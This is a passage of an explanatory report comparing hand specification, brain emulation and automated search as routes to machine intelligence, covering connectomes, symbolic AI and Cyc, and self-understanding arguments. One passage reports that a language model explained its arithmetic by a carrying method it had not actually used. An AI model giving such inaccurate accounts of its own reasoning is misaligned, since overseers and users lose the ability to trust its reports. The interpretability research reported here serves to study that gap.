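# Brain Emulation and Automated Search as Routes to Machine Intelligence: Which Is More Tractable?

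## Three routes to machine intelligence

Machine intelligence, or artificial intelligence (AI), is the ability of a built system to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or finding a way across an unfamiliar town. Proposals for building such a system fall into three families. Designers can write the intelligence down as facts, rules and procedures for a computer to follow. They can copy a brain in detail and run the copy on a computer. Or they can set up an automated search that tries many candidate systems, scores them and keeps those that do well.

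Specifying a mind requires a theory of thought explicit enough for a programmer to turn it into instructions for recognising a face or following a story. Copying a mind requires a scan of a brain and a set of update rules, which state how each kind of part changes from one moment to the next. Builders don't need to know why those parts together produce thought. Searching for a mind requires a method of scoring candidates and enough computing power to score an enormous number of them.

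People who favour copying brains often argue that designers cannot write an intelligence by hand because they do not understand their own minds well enough, whereas copying a brain does not require understanding it. It is an open question whether this argument is sound. Even if it is, search may avoid the same obstacle with fewer resources than a brain scan would need.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) listed four possible paths to human-level AI: direct programming (writing the program from scratch, perhaps with a database of world knowledge), machine learning (building a starting system and a learning algorithm, then exposing them to the right environment), artificial evolution (varying and selecting a population of AIs) and brain emulation (reproducing a brain neuron by neuron). Chalmers doubted that direct programming would be the successful route and ruled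 out none of the others. He gave no argument for this doubt and acknowledged that every path had so far proved surprisingly difficult. Machine learning and artificial evolution differ in how they produce the next candidate, but both are forms of search, so the four paths reduce to three routes.

In this report, intelligence means what a system can do. Chalmers likewise measured intelligence by behaviour and dispositions to behave, to set aside objections from philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that even a perfect copy of a brain might lack a mind. Whether a copied brain would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original, are serious questions, but their answers do not affect whether a system can design a working vaccine.

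### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. It adds up its inputs and, when the total passes a threshold, sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre to other cells. A synapse is the junction where a spike in one neuron makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The knee-jerk reflex uses a very simple circuit of neurons. A doctor's tap below the kneecap stretches the thigh muscle, which makes a sensory neuron fire. Its signal crosses a synapse in the spinal cord to a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract.

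A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The first, from 1986, covers the 302 neurons of a nematode worm. The largest whole-brain map so far is that of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from the MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work. The team cut the fly's brain and nerve cord into extremely thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software and human proofreaders then traced each neuron from slice to slice, which took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, published in September 2026, reports 125 million synaptic connections in the map.

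On a computer, a connectome is a large table of numbers. If neuron 3 makes five synapses onto neuron 7, the entry in row 7, column 3 is 5, with a minus sign if those synapses suppress firing. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) points out that the table omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. To simulate neural activity, modellers have to measure, guess or fit those values, then choose a rule for updating each neuron's state.

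The usual choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. In a simple version, neuron *i* holds a charge *V*, and at each time step

V_i(t+1) = λ·V_i(t) + Σ_j w_ij·s_j(t)

where λ is the share of charge that does not leak away, w_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*, and s_j is 1 if neuron *j* has just fired and 0 otherwise. When V_i reaches the threshold the neuron fires and its charge resets. Suppose the threshold is 10, each incoming spike adds 6, and a fifth of the charge leaks away per step. Two spikes in consecutive steps bring the charge to 4.8 + 6 = 10.8, and the neuron fires. If the second spike comes three steps after the first, the charge reaches only about 9.1 and nothing happens. A programmer can apply this rule to every neuron in a fly without any idea of what the fly is doing.

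### Training, learned representations and automated search

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers, loosely modelled on biological neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a signal to the next layer. A unit that helps detect spam might give a large positive weight to the word "lottery" and a negative one to the name of the recipient's sister.

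Training sets a network's weights automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as showing the network examples and adjusting the strength of its connections when it makes mistakes. The standard method is gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For example, a network with one weight, *w*, might need to turn an input of 2 into an output of 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so increasing *w* will lower the error. A step of one-tenth of the slope moves *w* to 2.6, the output to 5.2 and the squared error to 0.64, and a few more steps bring *w* very close to the correct value, 3. In large models, each step adjusts billions of weights at once.

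During training, a network acquires learned representations, which are internal encodings of its data that no designer wrote. In a network that processes images, early layers may come to detect edges and later layers may combine the edges into faces. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a more abstract case in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. The researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit. Yet when a user asks the model how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The tracing technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation,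 even on short prompts, but the findings show that a network can contain a working method that its builders did not design.

Automated search is any process that generates candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones without a designer choosing each step. For example, a program can plan a delivery round through twenty towns by swapping two stops at random and keeping the swap whenever the route gets shorter. Its author has to supply a way to measure distance but does not need to know what a good route looks like. Biological evolution is also a search of this kind, with survival and reproduction in place of the distance measure. A chess program's tree search is another example, which follows possible moves and replies and scores the positions they lead to. Gradient descent is also automated search, although it uses the slope of the error to pick the next candidate and does not have to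 rely on random changes.

Designers who use search still write the learning algorithm, choose the form of the network and define the score. They do not specify how to do the task, which is the part that is impossible to write according to the argument about self-understanding.

### Simulation and emulation

Copying needs a stricter definition, because a model can resemble a brain only in its results. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, provides the standard distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some suitable level of description. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where software can run an old machine's programs on a new one by reproducing the old machine's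 processor and memory, but not the electric currents in its circuits.

Sandberg and Bostrom also sketch a formal version. Let a system have an internal state *x* that changes according to a rule *f*, and let a function *g* turn that state into outputs *O*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

where *I* stands for the inputs. A model with its own rule *F* and output function *G* simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, the definition excludes chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow until the outputs diverge, and the brain is plausibly one of those. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard under which the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's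 own noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. The report adds that whether a model is an emulation depends on how it works, and that a model with the right kind of parts can still predict the brain badly.

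The diary is a thought experiment, but Tuthill and colleagues (2026) built something close to a real version of it in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked very realistically, even though the worm whose wiring controlled it has no legs. The researchers call their creation "biologically meaningless" and warn that lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that a model has captured the causes of behaviour in the animal.

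If machine intelligence means what a system can do, a simulation that reproduces only the brain's outward behavior may be enough. Emulation, which also reproduces the causes of that behavior, matters to the copying route because builders may not understand how a brain produces intelligence. If they don't, reproducing those causes is their only reason to expect the copy to behave intelligently in untested situations.

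### Five senses of "tractable"

Arguments about which route is more tractable often go wrong because "tractable" can mean at least five different things, and people treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim about a route is that it is possible in principle. Sandberg and Bostrom start from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can compute any function that a physical system can. If brain activity is such a function, a computer could reproduce it. They add that this does not make the computation feasible. Chalmers sets out two arguments that depend heavily on possibility in principle. The first is that a brain is a machine, so people can emulate it. The second is that evolution produced intelligence, so engineers can too.

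Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of brain is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. They think emulation needs mostly the first kind of knowledge, though researchers still need some theory to know which data are relevant and how to test the model. The argument that designers cannot understand their own minds concerns the second kind. It counts against specification, but it counts against copying or search only if those routes need the same understanding. Search seems not to need it, since the strategies of trained networks, in Anthropic's words, "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

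A route can pass both of those tests and still require more computing power than anyone can afford. Sandberg and Bostrom arrange possible brain models on a ladder of eleven levels, from the high-level modules of "classic AI" at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. Builders near the bottom need much less understanding but much more computation than those near the top. Estimates of what it would take to run a mouse or human brain, or to repeat the work of evolution on a computer, are claims about computing power. Besides arithmetic speed, that power includes memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips, which Zanichelli and colleagues identify as the main hardware limits for mammal-sized brains.

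Data and money are further constraints, and costs change quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome (some $5 million for the whole animal) to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Emulation also needs recordings of activity matched to the wiring of the same individual, and these remain exceptionally rare. The dispute over whether complete wiring diagrams will lead to working copies of larger brains is largely about data. For search, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Specification mainly requires expert labour, as in Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense by hand.

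Chalmers concludes that human-level AI will arrive "before long", by which he means within centuries. Readers can easily mistake this for the claim that it will arrive soon, which is the claim that forecasts test. An argument about what will happen within centuries can be sound without giving any reason to expect a brain emulation before a learning system, or within the working life of anyone now trying to build one.

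## What symbolic AI attempted and where it stopped

Symbolic AI attempts to create intelligence by writing down facts and rules. Its programs store these as strings of symbols and derive new facts from them by mechanical steps, much as a student derives a theorem from axioms. Nearly all AI research took this approach for roughly two decades from the mid-1960s.

### One inference, and what breaks it

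Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through a small example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Human readers answer at once, but a program needs something like these six rules:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- If you see an event, you know who did what.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
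- If you learn that someone you love has accomplished something significant, you are happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

Inside the program, each rule is a formula with variables. The rule about loving one's children reads

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

where ∀ stands for "for every", ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies". Call the parent Ana and the daughter Mia. The inference engine, which is the part of the program that applies the rules, starts from the fact that Mia is Ana's daughter and adds that Mia is Ana's child. Putting Ana for x and Mia for y, it adds that Ana loves Mia. Ana saw the step, so she knows that Mia walked. A first step is an accomplishment, so Ana is happy, so Ana is smiling. (Lenat and Marcus run the argument in reverse, assuming that the parent is not smiling and deriving a contradiction, but the rules are the same.) If someone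 asks why, the engine can print the whole chain. The language model in Anthropic's study, by contrast, described a method of addition that it had not used.

If Mia's first step takes her towards an open staircase, the rules still produce a smile, because none of them mentions stairs. A designer can add an exception for danger, then an exception to that exception for a parent who is already holding the child's hand, then another for a parent whose face is numb from the dentist. Lenat and Marcus describe the same nesting with teachers, who typically have sedentary jobs, except gym teachers, except one particular gym teacher, except while that teacher is recovering from an injury.

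If *n* circumstances can affect an answer, and each can be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Ten circumstances give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. Most combinations won't need their own rule, but somebody has to work out which ones do, and nobody has a full list of the circumstances.

A good generalisation can sometimes greatly reduce the number of rules needed. Recording that a moose is not a mouse, and likewise for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million rules. Lenat's team replaced them with the Linnaean classification and the rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is a branch of the other. But no one has made a similar classification of the things that can stop a parent smiling.

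### The symbol system hypothesis

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) set out the theory behind the approach. It defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns), combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", meaning action of the same scope as a human being's. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence.

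Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical claim that could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of working programs. By 1956 they had one that solved simple puzzles and proved theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Their General Problem Solver then generalized a method, means-ends analysis, which compares the current situation with the goal and applies whatever operation reduces the difference. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, since they had taken many of the General Problem Solver's mechanisms from records of people thinking aloud. They also argued that no rival theory was specific enough to compete. They wrote that limits to the hypothesis "have not yet become apparent".

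The sufficiency claim is limited because it leaves open who or what organises the system. A symbol system could be capable of intelligence even if nobody were able to write it. The claim also depends on what counts as a symbol. The reference article *Physical symbol system* summarises David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau's point that if any string of ones and zeros counts as symbols, the hypothesis is only that intelligence can run on a digital computer. A trained neural network would satisfy that version. The version discussed here is stronger and requires symbols that stand for things such as daughters and smiles.

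Expert systems, programs that contain a specialist's rules for one job, gave that version its best practical evidence. One of them, MYCIN, recommended drugs for bacterial infections. In Yu, Fagan and colleagues' *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), eight meningitis specialists compared its choices on ten cases with those of nine human prescribers, without knowing which were which. They gave MYCIN an acceptability rating of 65%, while the five faculty specialists among the prescribers scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by the same team, explains that the task was hard because the prescribers had to choose before anyone had identified the microbe.

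XCON was a commercial success. It turned customers' orders into complete computer configurations for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. By 1986, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year. But *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) found that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was getting harder. That is about a dozen rules every working day, for a program that covered only one manufacturer's products.

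### Cyc

Douglas Lenat concluded that expert systems were brittle because they lacked the common sense that underlies every speciality. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began to write it down in a project called Cyc, "knowing we had little chance of success" (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*). Lenat reasoned that a program couldn't learn common sense from text because it already needed common sense to understand the text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. A program can't tell which is meant without knowing about police and demonstrators. Lenat therefore planned to enter about a million rules by hand, which he expected to be enough for Cyc to learn more through reading and machine learning from the mid-1990s.

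Cyc's staff found the rules by reading random passages and asking what the writer had taken for granted. "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" makes sense only to someone who knows that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then generalized each discovery as far as they could (animals have heads, and anything with a head has only one) and recorded the contexts in which it holds. For example, the rule "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" does not hold during heart surgery.

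By 1995, 100 person-years of work had produced about a million rules and 100,000 concepts, and Lenat wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where learning could take over. By 2023 the total was 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions, and people still checked every assertion by hand. General-purpose inference is extremely slow in a language rich enough to express what people ordinarily say, so the team built more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules for jobs such as solving quadratic equations or working out whether one place lies inside another. They kept the general theorem prover as a last resort until they noticed that it had timed out on more than a million consecutive queries. Switching it off had no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

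Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among Cyc's customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing by combining an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with its rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to develop Cyc, markets it for running hospitals and supply chains.

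These are useful products, but Cyc's goal was general intelligence. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the project's cost at $200 million and concludes that it failed, because the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. The WIRED profile *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) quotes the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos calling Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". In a tribute written after Lenat's death in 2023 and reproduced in PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, even Marcus, his co-author and ally, wrote that he "never completely succeeded".

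### Making a mind or modelling a brain

Symbolic AI had a rival programme from the start. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) is the classic account of the choice between them. One camp treated the computer as a system for manipulating mental symbols, the other as a medium for modelling the brain. Frank Rosenblatt, who led the second camp, thought it easier to specify a physical system and study what it does than to specify intelligent behaviour and design a system to produce it. He asked "what kind of a system can evolve property X?" and believed people could answer this without knowing what logical structure X requires.

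Rosenblatt's perceptron was an early neural network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting its connections. "Modelling the brain" here meant training a network loosely based on neurons, not scanning and copying a brain. The 1988 choice therefore sets specification against what are now two separate routes, brain emulation and automated search.

In the early 1960s both camps had promising results and both had made extravagant claims. By 1970 the symbolic camp controlled the funding, the graduate programmes and the journals. The immediate cause was *Perceptrons*, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran a symbolic AI laboratory at MIT and competed with Rosenblatt for funds. They proved that a network with one layer of adjustable connections must become impractically large to do certain simple things, such as tell whether the number of dots in an image is odd or even. The proofs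 did not cover networks with more layers, but Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to them would be sterile, and most of the field believed them. Rosenblatt lost his funding and had trouble publishing.

Opinion shifted back toward neural networks in the 1980s, after symbolic researchers had spent a decade stuck on common sense. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 book that revived neural networks, sold 6,000 copies on its first day. The paper attributes neural networks' earlier defeat to a philosophical prejudice running from Plato to MIT, an explanation that favors the side Hubert Dreyfus had taken in the dispute since the 1960s. Its more modest explanation is more plausible. Perceptrons needed a lot of calculation to tell a horizontal line from a vertical one, while symbolic programs proved theorems with little effort, and researchers assumed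 that proving theorems was the harder and more important part of thinking.

### Three explanations for the stall

Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that everyday skill does not consist of following rules. A child who plays with water and sand for several years may learn what to do in a vast number of particular cases, and there may be no theory of those cases to write down. If so, each new rule will need more common sense to interpret it, and systems that learn from examples should do better. Cyc's proliferating contexts and exceptions fit the first prediction, and the second has held up well. Other predictions fared worse. Dreyfus had doubted that computers could play real chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion using fast search and largely hand-built rules for scoring positions. Dreyfus and Dreyfus also suggested in their 1988 paper that a network might need a humanlike body,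 needs and emotions to generalise as people do. Chatbots have no such body, yet their critics Lenat and Marcus conceded that they could converse about almost anything.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that we know more than we can tell. People recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to say how. If he was right, interviews with experts will yield incomplete rules, however patient the interviewer. Cyc's history supports Polanyi only in part. Much of what its staff wrote down, such as the fact that barns lack heads, had gone unsaid only because nobody bothers to mention it, and they could state it once they looked for it. When Cyc was too slow at some task, the team asked human experts how they avoided the cumbersome steps, and often turned the answers into a faster module. Other knowledge does seem hard to put into words. Lenat and Marcus doubt that English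 can express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could readily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. His explanation correctly predicts that symbolic AI would succeed at logic and diagnosing meningitis well before walking across a room. It explains less about Cyc, which stalled on problems that involve neither perception nor movement, such as working out who "they" refers to. It also ranks tasks by difficulty without implying that any of them is impossible.

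### The symbolic side's reply

Papert argued in an early reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that a critic's inability to imagine how an algorithm would work is no reason to believe that none exists. Symbolic researchers could add that they had succeeded wherever the domain was formal and its rules were complete, and symbolic proof checkers remain indispensable in mathematics.

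They also argued that nobody had tried at sufficient scale. Lenat thought that Roger Schank, who in the 1970s represented everyday situations as "scripts", would have arrived at something like Cyc if he had persevered. But the required scale kept growing. Minsky had once hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would do, and Lenat planned on a million. Even when Cyc had tens of millions, Lenat and Marcus wrote that its knowledge was "often not deep and broad enough". Outsiders had little chance to judge Cyc for themselves. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to the symbolic approach, suggests that Cyc's lukewarm reception may be partly due to its being a closed system.

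Another reply was that text leaves out obvious facts. Hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, so Lenat and Marcus expected systems trained on text to lack such knowledge and proposed that Cyc supply it. They reported that ChatGPT said Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Yet Cyc's staff had recovered unstated knowledge from ordinary prose by asking what the writer assumed. If people can infer such knowledge from prose, a network trained on enough prose might learn it too.

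Lenat and Marcus ended by recommending a combination of rules and statistical methods. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistical methods proposed links between mutations and diseases, and Cyc searched for a chain of biological causes that would explain each link. The chains often implied other facts about the patient that researchers could check in the records, such as a raised vitamin D level. This is a sensible use of rules, but it is no longer an attempt to build the whole mind from them.

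Hand specification stalled, and the learning methods that overtook it became the main example of what Richard Sutton later called "the Bitter Lesson". The record is still poor evidence that specification is impossible. Cyc was one project, and its cost, which Liu puts at $200 million over four decades, is in the same range as that of developing a single leading AI model today. More money might not have helped, since Cycorp found that larger teams generally got less done in total, but that finding concerns how to organise people who write rules. Showing that no team could ever succeed would take a different kind of argument, such as a proof that a mind cannot understand itself well enough to write itself down.

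## Whether designers can understand their own intelligence well enough to specify it

The argument that designers cannot write a mind by hand, however long they try, goes as follows:

1. Building an intelligence by design requires a specification, an explicit description of how the system should think.
2. Writing that specification requires the designers to understand their own intelligence.
3. No mind can understand something as complex as itself.
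4. Therefore, building an intelligence by design will fail.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is true by definition, but premise 2 is less certain. *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Deep Blue, which found winning chess moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat. Designers might likewise specify a general intelligence unlike their own. But nobody has a theory of such an intelligence, and symbolic researchers, from Newell and Simon to Cyc's staff, started from human thought.

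Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which can mean three things. It can be a claim about logic (a complete self-description would be contradictory or endless), about capacity (a brain has no room for a description of itself) or about access (people cannot observe their own thinking). Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Logic

A machine that carries a complete description of itself seems to need a description of that description, and so on forever. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to avoid this regress in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951). He imagined a reservoir of loose parts and a machine, D, with three components. Component A builds whatever machine an instruction describes. Component B copies instructions, as a tape punch duplicates a tape. Component C runs A, then B, puts the copied instruction into the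 new machine and releases that machine. If D is given an instruction that describes D, it builds a second D and gives it a copy of the instruction, so it reproduces itself completely. The instruction doesn't have to describe itself, because B can copy it without interpreting it.

The same trick works in English. Anyone who obeys the following line will write out the whole line again:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

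The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a more general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. For every computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another, some program *e* behaves like *f(e)*. For example, let *f(p)* be a program that counts the instructions in the text *p*. By the theorem, some program *e* behaves like *f(e)*, so *e* counts its own instructions. The same construction works for any other computation a program might perform on its own text.

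None of this amounts to understanding, since a photocopier can duplicate a contract without understanding it. But it does refute the claim that complete self-description is impossible. Von Neumann also concluded that machines below a certain level of complexity can only make things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build their equals or even their superiors.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to derive a stronger limit from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961). The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent formal system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel constructed a formula, G, that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". A proof of G would contradict what G states, so a consistent system cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas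 argued that every machine is a formal system in physical form, and so has a formula that it cannot produce as true but that a person can see to be true. Engineers can add G to the machine's axioms, but this creates a different machine with its own unprovable formula. Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can do.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that philosophers have raised numerous objections, including a serious one about consistency. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including G, so a person can see that G is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem rules out proving this inside the system, and establishing from outside that a machine as complicated as a brain is consistent would be very hard. Hilary Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines.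 Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, and that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds. He wrote that a consistent machine could not do so, but that the restriction does not apply to "a mind which is not a machine", which comes close to assuming what he set out to prove.

Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would barely support premise 3. Gödel's construction depends on the system's ability to describe its own rules of proof in arithmetic, and it limits only what the system can prove. The argument would also apply to any computer program, including a brain emulation or a trained network, so it gives no reason to prefer those routes over specifying intelligence directly. The shortfall it identifies is also small. Lucas called the question that the machine cannot answer "niggling", and a machine with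 this limitation might still design a vaccine. He also allowed that people might one day create minds by building systems too complicated to understand in terms of their parts, although he would not have called those systems machines.

### Capacity

According to a well-known saying, if the human brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it. In *Modern Adage*, the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2016) traced the saying to a 1977 book by George Pugh, who wrote that his father, Emerson Pugh, had said it around 1938. The saying assumes that a brain must become harder to understand as it becomes better at understanding. But a brain made of many copies of one circuit might be far more capable than a single copy and scarcely harder to understand.

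In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested that human brains might simply happen to be too weak to understand themselves. He pointed out that a giraffe's brain is remarkably similar to a human one, yet obviously cannot understand itself. This argument does not depend on a general law that no mind can understand itself, but it also gives no evidence that humans share the giraffe's limitation.

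Von Neumann's more careful version starts from a result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who modelled a neuron as a box that fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs are. They proved that a finite network of these boxes can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Von Neumann then asked how long such a description would be. It is easy to explain how an organism might recognise triangles with straight sides, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their outlines or consist only of shading, and each addition makes the description longer. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of visual analogy, the general ability to see that one thing resembles another. Von Neumann thought it possible that the simplest definition of visual analogy was the wiring of the visual brain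 itself.

After the lecture, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether it was a problem that someone must first describe the behaviour in words. Von Neumann answered that the real difficulty was keeping the description short enough to read in a lifetime. He guessed that people could describe the brain's outward functions in ten or twenty years, but suspected that a network built from their description would be much larger than a real brain, perhaps too large to fit in the universe.

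Von Neumann suggested that the brain's wiring may be its own shortest description. If so, no theorist will replace it with a page of principles, but someone who copied the wiring would still have a description. His argument therefore supports copying as much as it counts against specification. However, he thought builders were unlikely to make automata much more complex than those of 1948 without "a very advanced and subtle theory" of automata and information. Trained neural networks, which the If Anyone Builds It website describes as "grown rather than crafted", are a strong counterexample, since their builders have no such theory.

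Premise 3 is also about a single mind, but designers work in groups and write things down. No engineer keeps the whole design of an airliner in their head. Thousands of people each understand a part, and drawings and databases hold the details. This works because an airliner divides into parts that people can understand more or less separately. If every part of a mind depended closely on every other, adding people and written records would help much less. The fact that a brain is no larger than itself does not show whether minds are organised this way.

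### Access

People might be unable to observe how their own minds work even if the workings were simple. Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell is about this limit, and *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known experiments on it. In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked, virtually everyone denied that position could have affected their choice.

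In another experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs. One pair was "ocean–moon", which the researchers hoped would make students say "Tide" when they later named a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the target words, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box.

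Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying general beliefs about what usually causes what, not by observing their own mental processes. In one study, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who read the scene without the description predicted a very similar effect. The two groups would agree if both were relying on the same beliefs about fiction.

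The researchers acknowledged that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that the experiment tested the wrong thing. The position of the stockings was a cause of the decision process, and people could observe that process accurately without knowing its cause.

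Newer experiments have found much better self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Strangers who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate than the participant about how he or she had chosen, so participants were probably not just inferring their weights from their own behaviour. Participants were less accurate, though still better than chance, at reporting their method, such as whether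 they had considered every attribute or taken a short cut.

These results weaken the claim that people have little insight into their own thinking, but they give a programmer only a small part of a specification. Someone who can say that the kitchen mattered twice as much as the traffic has explained how to combine two scores, but not how to judge a kitchen from a photograph. Nisbett and Wilson borrow a simpler example from the psychologist George Miller. People can usually give their mother's maiden name at once, but when asked how they found it, they can only say that it came to them.

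Even if people could not observe their own thinking at all, premise 3 would not follow. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by counting shoppers' choices, which did not require the shoppers to notice it. Physiologists likewise understand kidneys well without being able to introspect on them.

### The size of the design

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that the design of a brain is far smaller than the finished brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position can hold one of four bases, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome comes to

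3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 million bytes.

A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. At 4 bits for the strength of each, they come to

10¹⁴ × 4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ bits = 50 terabytes,
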